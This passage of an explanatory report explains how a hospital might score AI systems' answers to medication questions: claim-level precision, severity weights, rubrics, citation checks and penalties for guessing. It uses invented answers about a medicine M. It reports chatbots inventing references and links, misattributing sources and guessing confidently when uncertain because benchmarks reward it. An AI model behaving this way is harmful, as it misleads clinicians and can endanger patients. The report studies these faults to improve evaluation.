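Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported 42% of the claims made by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58% of those made by ChatGPT, and 71% of those made by PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Those systems are long out of date, but the assumptions behind the scores still matter. The researchers assumed that all claims are equally important and that the trusted source does not contradict itself. Neither assumption holds for medicines, because a dose matters more than the colour of a tablet, and two editions of the product information can give different limits.

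### Where splitting and checking fail

A claim can change meaning when a program extracts it from its sentence. Suppose an answer states that patients over 65 may take 40 mg of M a day, and the program shortens this to "patients may take 40 mg of M a day". If 40 mg is the correct limit for younger adults, a grader could mark the claim true and miss a dangerous error. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that such changes can produce a misleadingly high score.

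Adding context to a claim can also introduce errors. A grader cannot check "it should be halved" without knowing what "it" refers to, so the program has to fill in the missing words, and it may fill in the wrong ones. *TriQua* (2026) compared several methods and found that VeriScore's claims were the easiest to understand on their own but less often faithful to the original text.

Medical answers seem to be harder to split into individual claims than biographies. According to *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), *MedScore* (2025) found that FActScore's method produced many redundant, incomplete or invented claims from medical text, while VeriScore often left claims out.

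However, the errors are sometimes uncommon. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers inspected 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 that needed more context. Kartáč and colleagues found problems in 11 of 120 passages from answers to vets' questions. Correcting these problems changed the affected passages' scores by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and hardly changed the average score for all 120. A hospital can probably use a program to split answers into claims, as long as a pharmacist checks every claim about a dose or an interaction against the original sentence.

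Precision also depends on how many claims the program splits an answer into. An answer with seven true claims and one false one has a precision of 88%. If the program splits one of the true claims into four, the same answer has ten true claims out of eleven, or 91%. The team should therefore use the same program with the same settings for both systems.

Even when an answer is split into claims correctly, the check on those claims can fail. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that human graders had marked as unsupported. The graders were wrong about three, and one resulted from an inconsistency in Wikipedia. In the veterinary study, experts agreed only moderately on whether the quoted sources supported a claim (0.62 out of 1).

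### One wrong dose among eight claims

The invented answer below responds to the earlier question about M and antibiotic N for a 70-year-old woman, and contains eight claims. The last column rates how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and someone acted on it, from 1 (none) to 5 (direct harm to the patient).

| Claim in the invented answer | True? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| M comes as tablets | Yes | 1 |
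| The tablets keep at room temperature | Yes | 1 |
| She can take M with or without food | Yes | 2 |
| Headache is a common side effect | Yes | 2 |
| One small study of M with N found extra bleeding | Yes | 3 |
| Another small study found none | Yes | 3 |
| Unusual bruising can be a sign of bleeding | Yes | 3 |
| Her highest daily dose is 40 mg | No, it is 20 mg | 5 |

Seven of the eight claims are true, so precision is 88%. It would also be 88% if the only mistake were about storage, even though that mistake would merely spoil some tablets and the actual one could cause an overdose.

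Weighting claims by severity gives the two cases different scores. If the weights are the ratings in the table, the answer with the wrong dose gets 15 of 20 points, or 75%. Kartáč and colleagues raise each rating to the power of 2.426. They chose this exponent so that claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight if all five ratings were equally common. With these weights, the wrong dose lowers the score to 53%, while a mistake about storage would have left it at 99%. Their scores measure whether quoted sources support the claims, but the same calculation works for scoring whether the claims are true.

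The drop from 75% to 53% comes entirely from the choice of exponent, and the ratings are also uncertain. Kartáč and colleagues' experts agreed less about harm (0.46) than about support. The team should therefore fix its weights before it sees results, for instance by giving every claim about a maximum dose a 5. It should also have pharmacists judge the actual errors, because a rating based on the kind of claim would be the same for a wrong dose of 21 mg as for one of 40 mg.

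Averages can hide dangerous errors, even with severity weights. Suppose a system writes 50 answers like this one, with eight claims each, and its only mistakes are a wrong dose in each of five answers. Its precision is 99% and its severity-weighted score is 95%, but 10% of its answers could lead to an overdose. The report to the chief pharmacist should therefore include the share of answers with at least one serious error.

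### Why longer answers contain more errors

If each claim has a probability e of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

An answer with eight claims, each with a 2% risk of error, has a 15% chance of containing a mistake. With 40 claims, the chance is 55%. A system with a lower error rate per claim can therefore give more faulty answers if it makes more claims in each one. With a 1% error rate and 40 claims per answer, 33% of its answers will contain an error, more than twice the share for a system that writes eight claims at 2%.

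The formula is only a rough guide because errors are not independent. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those at the beginning, partly because one error led to others. When errors cluster like this, fewer answers contain errors than the formula predicts, so it is better to count the faulty answers directly.

A longer answer may also contain something the pharmacist needs, so it would be unfair to judge it only by its chance of error. The team can report length and completeness next to the error rate, or give both systems the same word limit if the product allows it.

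### Rubrics and omissions

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, with points for each. Because the criteria include what the answer should contain, a rubric detects omissions as well as errors. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which contains 5,000 health conversations and criteria written by 262 physicians. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for things an answer should not do, and a model judge decides whether the answer meets each one. A conversation's score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. HealthBench then averages these scores and sets a negative average to zero.

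For the question about M and N, pharmacists might award 10 points for giving the 20 mg limit, 8 for explaining that the studies of N disagree, and 2 for naming a sign of bleeding. They might subtract 10 for a dose above the limit. The answer with eight claims earns 8 + 2 − 10 = 0 points, so it scores 0%. A reply containing only "20 mg a day" would have perfect precision, but it would earn 10 of the 20 points, or 50%, because it doesn't answer the question about N.

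HealthBench also has a worst-of-several-runs score. Evaluators ask a system each question several times, keep the lowest score for each question, and average those scores. This exposes rare failures that an ordinary average hides. If a system gives a wrong dose in 5% of its replies to a question, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 replies contains the error. The measure suits a hospital, where many pharmacists may ask the same question and each sees only one reply.

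*GAPS* (2025) objects that physicians set HealthBench's rubric weights without a clear reason for ranking one criterion above another, and proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that graders may interpret vague criteria, such as "does not overstate certainty", in different ways. The pharmacists can prevent some of these differences by naming the exact figure or statement that earns the points.

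Partial credit is another problem, because an answer can score points for politeness and general advice while missing what matters. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,500 Chinese medical cases, scoring each case on 30 criteria. The models met 60% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 39% of the case-specific ones. They did particularly badly on interactions and contraindications.

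Zheng and colleagues introduced a score that gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten criteria. The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52% of the criteria on average but scored only 33%. Most of that gap comes from the formula, which subtracts nine from the number of criteria met and divides by 21. For example, an answer that meets 16 of the 30 criteria goes from 53% to 33%, even though it is well above the threshold. The score also weights all criteria equally, so it does not distinguish dangerous omissions from trivial ones.

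OpenAI has since released *HealthBench Professional*, which uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT for help with patient care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians review each rubric. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's results. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 outside it, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and answers written by physicians scored 43.7. Newer models have since been released.

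These figures do not show that the product is safer than a doctor. OpenAI made both the test and the winning product, and thorough answers may score higher on rubrics than the short replies that busy doctors write. In Zheng and colleagues' study, physicians' answers met only 34% of the criteria on average.

### The FACTS Leaderboard

Google's FACTS Leaderboard brings several of these methods together. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts:

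- Grounding tests whether a long answer sticks to a document that the model receives with the question.
- Multimodal uses questions about images, with a list of essential facts for each.
- Parametric tests factual knowledge from memory.
- Search tests whether a model can find answers with a search engine, which is the same for every model.

Google publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Parametric, for example, has 1,052 of each. Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, runs all the evaluations. The table gives some December 2025 results as percentages, with 95% confidence intervals for the four parts.

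| Model | Average | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 46.1 ± 3.6 | 76.4 ± 1.8 | 83.8 ± 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 46.9 ± 3.6 | 63.2 ± 2.0 | 63.9 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 44.1 ± 3.5 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 77.7 ± 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 ± 2.3 | 25.7 ± 3.1 | 58.6 ± 2.1 | 75.3 ± 1.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 39.2 ± 3.5 | 30.6 ± 2.0 | 73.2 ± 1.7 |

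Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have almost the same average score, but GPT-5 scores 14 points higher on Search and Gemini scores 7 points higher on Parametric. A hospital choosing a system that looks up documents would learn more from the Search and Grounding scores than from the average.

Grounding fails an entire answer if it contains one unsupported claim. Model judges also fail answers that are too vague to be useful, so a model cannot score well by saying very little. Multimodal likewise requires an answer to include the essential facts and contain no contradictions. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (65% against 59%) but covered the essential facts less often (60% against 68%).

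Accuracy and attempted accuracy rank models differently here too. On Parametric, OpenAI's o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and o3 only 2%. GPT-5 therefore had higher attempted accuracy (64.3% against 58.2%) and answered about 31% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 41% for o3. On Search, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was more than ten points higher than Claude 4.5 Opus's, although their attempted accuracy was nearly equal (87.6% and 88.2%).

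The questions differ from those that pharmacists ask. Grounding includes medical documents, but its writers avoided tasks that need expert knowledge. One Search question asks which month the European Medicines Agency gave a medicine orphan status (for treatments of rare diseases) and identifies the medicine only by its number in a database. A system could answer such questions well and still overlook a lower dose limit for older patients.

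## Scoring sources

The source transparency score records what readers would find if they followed each citation. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Graders have to check the sources partly on behalf of people who won't.

### Six checks, in order

For each claim, a grader works through the first five checks below and records the first that fails. The sixth check applies to the whole answer.

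| Check | How an invented answer about medicine M could fail it |
|---|---|
| Does the claim carry a citation? | It gives the 20 mg limit without a source |
| Does the source exist? | It cites a journal article that nobody wrote |
| Can the reader reach it? | It links to a journal that the hospital cannot open |
| Does it support the claim? | It cites a leaflet with no dose for older patients |
| Is it authoritative and current? | It cites the previous edition for a limit of 40 mg |
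| Does the answer disclose conflicting sources? | It cites only the study that found no bleeding |

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI and health misinformation, groups the checks into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. The paper argues that a conventional list of citations often shows only that the sources exist, and not always reliably. Asking the questions in this order saves work, because nobody can judge whether a source supports a claim without finding it first.

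For the fourth check, the source must contain the claim itself, including the dose and the group of patients. A source that only covers the same topic is not enough. One practical rule is that the grader must be able to copy out the passage that supports the claim.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures summarise the results of the fourth check:

citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations / all claims

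citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Here is another invented answer about M and antibiotic N, with five claims, all of them true, and six citations.

| Claim | Citations | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Her highest daily dose is 20 mg | Current product information | 1 of 1 |
| The previous edition allowed 40 mg | Previous edition | 1 of 1 |
| One small study of M with N found extra bleeding | The study, and a review that describes it | 2 of 2 |
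| Another small study found none | A leaflet that does not mention N, and a study of a different antibiotic | 0 of 2 |
| Unusual bruising can be a sign of bleeding | None | – |

The citations fully support three of the five claims, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their claim, so precision is 67%.

Each measure is easy to inflate on its own. If the answer had cited only the current product information for the dose, its precision would have been 100% and its recall 20%. A system could attach every document it found to every claim, which would raise recall but lower precision by burying the useful citations among useless ones.

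The team also needs a rule for claims that need more than one citation. For example, the claim that M's limit fell from 40 mg to 20 mg may need both editions of the product information. The team can reasonably count that claim as supported and both citations as supporting it, even though neither is enough alone.

### Why a wrong citation misleads more than a missing one

The last two claims in the table are true and lower recall by the same amount, but they affect a pharmacist differently. She can see that the claim about bruising has no source, so she knows she would have to look it up. The claim about the second study has two citations, but both are to irrelevant documents. If she doesn't open them, they falsely reassure her that the claim is supported. If she does, she wastes time reading them and may wrongly conclude that the claim is false.

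Research suggests that references do reassure clinicians. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, checking the references made doctors feel secure about a model's answers. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations substantially more when they were split into claims, each linked to a guideline, than when they came with traditional explanations. This extra trust is useful when the links support the claims but dangerous otherwise.

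The team should therefore report the two faults separately. In this answer, 20% of the claims have no citation, and another 20% have only citations that don't support them.

### From search engines to research agents

The idea behind these scores is older than today's chatbots. Under an early framework, Attributable to Identified Sources, human graders judged whether a source identified in the answer supported a statement. Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) then used citation recall and precision to score search engines that write answers. At the time, these systems often cited sources that were irrelevant to the claim.

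Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, applied the method to medicine with SourceCheckup, a program that writes medical questions, puts them to language models and checks whether the sources support the statements in the answers. The first version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), appeared when there was very little evidence on whether language models could substantiate medical claims, according to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*. In that version, the program agreed with the consensus of three US doctors 88% of the time. Even when a model used retrieval and its links worked, the sources did not always fully support its answer.

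In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to deep research agents, which search in many steps and write a long report. They put 303 questions to nine publicly available search and research systems, giving 2,727 answers. Of the questions, 168 were on debated issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. For every answer, they built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One showed which sources each statement cited, and the other showed which sources a model judge found to support it.

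Comparing the grids gives citation accuracy, which is the same as citation precision, and citation thoroughness, which is the share of all supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites. If three listed sources all give the 20 mg limit and the answer cites one of them, recall for that claim is 100% but thoroughness is 33%. A pharmacist usually needs only one good source for a dose, so recall suits her better.

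The table gives some of the results from August 2025. All are percentages except the number of sources. A statement counts as unsupported if none of the sources listed with the answer supports it, whether or not the statement cites them.

| System | Sources per answer | Sources never cited | Relevant statements unsupported | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 0 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
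| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 66.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6 | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 57.5 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 51.7 | 58.9 | 31.4 |

YouChat shows why citation precision is not enough. About 72% of its citations supported their statement, but three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source. Its citation recall on relevant statements therefore cannot have been much above 25%. It also listed by far the most sources but never cited two-thirds of them, so a long list of sources is poor evidence of careful research.

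The exact figures are uncertain. The model judge's decisions on support correlated only moderately with those of human graders (0.62 on 100 checks). Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile because they imply three or four correct citations per answer but far less than one supported relevant statement. The correct citations may have been attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The differences between systems are often too large for such problems to explain, but newer models have since appeared, so the ranking may have changed.

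Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left about 15% of the links out of their calculations because their software could not open them, due to paywalls or missing pages. This can raise a score considerably. Suppose an answer has 100 citations, of which 15 cannot be opened and 60 of the rest support their claims. Precision is 71% without the unreadable sources and 60% with them. The hospital should report both figures, and test the links from its own computers, since it may subscribe to journals that the software could not open.

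### The broadcasters' study

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used journalists as graders. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took 30 common questions that audiences had asked and put them, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists then graded the 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities.

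Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, more than any other kind of problem. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. The four assistants were nearly equal on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

Gemini got this result largely because 42% of its answers gave no link to any specific article or page, and 54% attributed information to a source incorrectly or in a way nobody could verify. One answer on the Los Angeles fires credited several points to CBC News, but none of its five links led there. The questions may have contributed, because each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible, and Gemini may have named the broadcaster in response. Ordinary users rarely add such a request, so they may see this fault less often.

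The journalists also had a stake in the result, because they were judging how rival products used their employers' work. Their single rating for sourcing covered missing citations, unsupported claims and false attributions, so it is hard to tell what needs fixing in a system. The EBU and BBC's accompanying toolkit is more useful for designing a test because it lists invented links, inaccessible sources and unverifiable attributions as separate faults.

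In the study, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A system could make the same mistake with medicines by citing product information that does not mention antibiotic N as evidence that the combination is safe. Graders should fail any citation that relies on the absence of information in a source, unless the source states that it is complete on that point.

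The BBC's own results suggest some improvement. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in its first test, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in the 2025 study. Sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for three of the assistants but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The comparison is rough, because the first test used paid versions of some products and the samples were small (362 and 237 answers).

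The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. It was still relying on the October 2025 figures the following summer, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Invented references

*When fluency outpaces provenance* cites earlier evaluations that found invented references and errors in references to real articles. It warns that one audit of five chatbots used adversarial prompts, so that audit's results may not apply to routine use. An audit for the hospital should instead count the references that systems give when asked the hospital's ordinary questions.

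Web search does not fully prevent made-up sources. In the broadcasters' study, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all gave convincing links to pages that did not exist. Some links appeared to lead to the broadcasters' own sites, and Norway's NRK worried readers would think it had quietly removed articles on divisive subjects.

To audit references, a grader looks up each title and author in a library catalogue and checks that any identifier leads to the same work. Pages move and websites close, so a dead link alone does not prove that a system invented the source. The grader should also search for the title and look for an archived copy. The grader then sorts the references into three groups: real sources with correct details, real sources with wrong details, and sources that could not be found.

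As with false claims, a low rate of invented references adds up over an answer. If a system gives four references per answer and each has an independent 5% chance of being invented, about 19% of its answers will contain at least one invented reference.

### Authority, date and conflict

A source can fully support a claim and still be the wrong one to use. When a broadcaster asked Copilot about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article supported the claim, but the information was almost 20 years out of date.

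Recent tests still find this problem. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right, but that Gemini and Claude sometimes gave a rate for the asylum seekers' allowance that was more than a year out of date.

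Full Fact also found an error that simple citation checks can miss. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526. Both figures were right, but the total included August 1, so the result was wrong. If an answer calculates a dose from a patient's weight, graders should check the calculation as well as the sources for its numbers.

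A source's authority is harder to score than its date because authority depends on the claim. A manufacturer's press release is good evidence that the company has announced a new tablet, but weak evidence that the tablet is safer than a competitor's. The pharmacists can reduce disputes by listing acceptable sources for each kind of claim before the test. For a maximum dose, they might accept only the current product information and the hospital's guidelines.

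A chatbot can also score well for the authority of its sources and still get facts wrong. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports the company's test of 12,542 news answers from four chatbots. About 15% of the answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, and over 45% cited a commercial source such as a retailer or an investment bank. Claude had the best average score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained at least one factual error, compared with about 9% for ChatGPT. The exact rates are uncertain because the company used its own AI judges, which agreed with its experts 86% of the time. Even so, the gap between the two models is much too large for source scores to replace fact-checking.

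The last check is whether the answer tells the reader about sources that disagree. DeepTRACE has a related measure, which counts an answer to a debated question as one-sided unless it includes points for and against. By that standard, 55% to 95% of the research agents' answers were one-sided. The rule is too simple for medicine, where one large trial can outweigh several weak studies and equal treatment would mislead. The pharmacists should instead list the conflicting sources that a good answer must mention. For M and N, these are the two small studies. An answer to a settled question may also need to mention a conflicting source, because a colleague who has the previous edition will find 40 mg there and wonder which figure is right.

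### Did the source produce the answer?

A citation can pass all these checks even if the cited document played no part in producing the answer. One system may write the 20 mg limit from memory of its training and then attach a suitable document, while another may copy the limit from that document. The two answers could be identical, so no grader could tell from the text which system had used the document. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues point out that what models learn in training makes it difficult to ensure that they rely only on the documents they retrieve.

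The difference matters when facts change. If the limit for M falls again, to 10 mg, a system that answers from memory may still give 20 mg and cite the new edition.

Records of the search help a little. The tools that Lucas and colleagues built include a measure of whether the retrieved passages support each claim, which is different from checking whether the visible citations support it. If the limit appears in none of the retrieved passages, the system must have got it elsewhere. If it appears in one, the system may still have retrieved that passage without using it.

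The team could get stronger evidence by changing M's limit to an invented 15 mg in a closed copy of the document collection and asking the question again. If the answer changes to 15 mg, the system is using the document for that question. If it stays at 20 mg, the system is probably relying on memory or another source. The vendor would have to cooperate, and the altered copy must never reach the wards.

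### Results for systems A and B

In the invented pharmacy test, graders find that citations fully support 90% of system A's claims and 70% of system B's. These figures measure citation recall, so they don't show which system is more often right. B could make fewer factual errors and still leave pharmacists to find sources for 30% of its claims.

The difference is larger for whole answers. If each answer contained eight claims and the failures were independent, 43% of A's answers would have full support, but only 6% of B's. The team should also report recall separately for claims about doses and interactions.

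## Scoring honesty under uncertainty

Accuracy scoring gives zero to both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, so a test of honesty under uncertainty needs different rules. Those rules also have to identify systems that abstain too readily and systems whose stated confidence has little relation to how often they are right.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A guess with a 10% chance of being the correct limit for medicine M earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that abstaining never gives the best expected score under right-or-wrong grading, however little the system knows. Students face the same incentive in an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers.

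"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit but could still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented details. The researchers argue that developers tune models to do well on such tests and so keep teaching them to guess. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

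The paper also explains why models have so much to guess about. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will invent at least a fifth of birthdays after its first stage of training. Much the same may be true of dose limits for rarely used medicines. Looking up documents fills some of the gaps but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because under right-or-wrong grading, guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

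This argument shows that guessing raises benchmark scores, but not how much of the guessing in real products comes from benchmarks rather than from other parts of training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version with an added experiment in *Nature*, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments*, runs four models on every SimpleQA question under different instructions about abstaining. A hospital could copy that design, because an instruction can change how often a model answers without changing the information it has learned.

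### Setting the penalty

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose k points. A system with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)k

by answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). If the team wants answering to pay only when confidence exceeds some threshold t, it sets k/(1 + k) equal to t and solves for k:

k = t/(1 − t)

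The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Kalai and colleagues list 2 points for 75%, but their formula gives 3. Lei and colleagues' thresholds, described earlier, are lower for the same penalty because their scoring also deducts 2 points for a needless refusal.

In the invented pharmacy test, the 50 ordinary questions and the 25 controls have known answers. System A answers all 75, 57 correctly and 18 wrongly. System B answers 54 correctly and 6 wrongly, and abstains on 15. A is therefore ahead on accuracy, by 76% to 72%. The table shows how the two systems' scores change as the penalty rises.

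| Threshold t | Penalty per error | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 57 | 54 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 39 | 48 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| 90% | 9 | −105 | 0 |

The order of A and B changes at 20% because A gave 15 more answers than B, adding 3 correct ones and 12 wrong ones, a 20% success rate. Those extra answers are worth having only if the hospital would accept an answer with a one-in-five chance of being right, which it obviously wouldn't for doses. At 90%, even B does no better than a system that never answers, because exactly 90% of its answers are correct.

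The choice of t is a judgement about harm. A threshold of 75% means that one wrong answer cancels three correct ones, and a chief pharmacist may reasonably want a higher or lower threshold. She should choose it before anyone sees the results, but the report should still print several rows of the table so that readers with other priorities can find the row that suits them. The rule also treats all errors alike, so it doesn't replace the separate count of serious errors.

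Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in the question itself, as some national exams do. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does can each score best under a different unstated penalty, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. Stating the threshold also lets evaluators repeat the questions at several thresholds and check whether the system answers fewer of them, and gets fewer wrong, as the threshold rises. The researchers call this behavioural calibration.

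Pharmacists on a busy ward won't type a threshold into every message, so the hospital's main test should use ordinary messages. A side experiment with stated thresholds is still useful. If A answers all 75 questions even when told that each error loses 9 points, the hospital can't make it more cautious just by instructing it.

### Two public benchmarks

The net score in AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. That is low for medicine. At a threshold of 75%, with the same answers, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 instead of 46, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 44 instead of 54. Claude would lead only if the threshold were below about 35%.

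Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% in April 2026, but its hallucination rate was nearly 90%. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than a third of all questions. The newer models' published figures work out at roughly 69% for Claude and 12% for Gemini.

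The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes correct answers. A system with 95 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions has a rate of 100%. One with 50 correct answers, 25 wrong ones and 25 abstentions has a rate of 50%, although it makes five times as many errors. A hospital should look at the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions before any ratio.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline questions they cannot properly answer. According to Bronder's summary in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the benchmark showed that abstention remained unsolved and that training models to reason made them worse at it. Lei and colleagues' newer results on reasoning, described earlier, agree. A hospital should therefore run its test with the reasoning setting its staff will use.

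### Abstaining on the right questions

The penalty rule applies to questions with a known answer, so the team scores the 20 unsettled questions separately. In the invented results, A abstains on 4 of them and B on 14.

| Invented result | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unsettled questions | 4 of 20 (20%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Abstained on answerable questions | 0 of 75 (0%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
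| Abstentions on unsettled questions, as a share of all abstentions | 4 of 4 (100%) | 14 of 29 (48%) |

A presented 16 open questions as settled, and B presented 6. B also abstained selectively, doing so far more often on questions whose answers nobody knows. A system that abstained at random would have similar rates in the first two rows. A does better in the bottom row only because it hardly ever abstained.

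Graders should record whether a system says that it doesn't know the answer or that the evidence is unsettled. A pharmacist who reads "I don't know whether M is safe with N" may start a long search, since somebody else might know. If she reads "Two small studies disagree" instead, she learns that searching further is unlikely to settle the question. Both responses count as abstentions, but only the second fully answers an unsettled question. When the answer is known, as with an established dose limit, a system that says nobody knows is making a false claim.

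A system can also abstain too much. If it declined every question, it would get full marks on the unsettled questions and 0 points on the answerable ones, which at a threshold of 90% is far better than A's −105. One remedy is to deduct r points for each abstention on an answerable question. Answering then has the higher expected score when p is greater than (k − r)/(1 + k). With a wrong-answer penalty of 3, B stays ahead of A until each needless abstention loses more than 2.2 points. That is a large deduction if the user only has to spend a few minutes reading the product information, though perhaps not in an emergency.

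It is harder to say why B abstained on those 15 questions. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) separates self-knowledge, recognising the limits of what one knows, from self-expression, producing an answer one does know. Kusuma and colleagues worked with Pythia, a model whose training data is public, so they could search the data for the answers. An earlier method had labelled a question unanswerable for a model unless the model got it right every time. They found the answers to 94.7% of the questions labelled this way in the training data, so the model had been trained on those answers but could not reliably reproduce them.

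Their labels depend on a model judge, which agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, and they count a fact as known if it appeared even once in the training data, which is a generous definition. A hospital can't search a vendor's training data, but if the product looks up documents, the team can read the search log. The log shows whether the product abstained after the search returned the right passage or after it returned nothing, and the vendor would fix those two faults differently.

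### Hedged answers

Many answers fall between a plain statement and a plain abstention. The team needs written rules for these, because otherwise a system could avoid every penalty by adding "possibly". The table applies one set of rules to hypothetical answers about the highest daily dose of M for a 70-year-old patient. The correct answer is 20 mg.

| Invented answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "Probably 20 mg" | Correct |
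| "Probably 40 mg" | Wrong |
| "20 mg or 40 mg, I can't tell which" | Abstention |
| "Lower than for younger adults, but I don't know the figure" | Abstention, with a note that the partial information is true |
| "40 mg. Always consult a doctor" | Wrong |

The scoring rules follow from what the pharmacist is likely to do with an answer. Denecke and Gabarron's study suggests that she is likely to treat "probably 40 mg" as 40 mg, so a wrong figure should be marked wrong even if it is hedged. If an answer offers two figures and doesn't choose between them, she has to check the product information, as she would after "I don't know", so it should be scored the same way. These rules are close to those of SimpleQA and its revised version.

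Some teams convert phrases such as "high confidence" into percentages so that they can check them against results. The conversion needs a fixed table. When a model did the converting in Bronder's experiment, it turned "high" into 85% in one run and 90% in another. It also gave a single number to an answer that expressed high confidence on one point and low confidence on another. Asking the system for a percentage directly avoids some of these problems.

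### Calibration

If a system states its confidence in each answer as a percentage, the team can check whether those percentages match how often it is right. When a calibrated system states 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. Suppose A and B each state either 95% or 80% with every answer in the invented test.

| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60 | 48 (80%) |
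| A | 80% | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| B | 95% | 40 | 37 (92.5%) |
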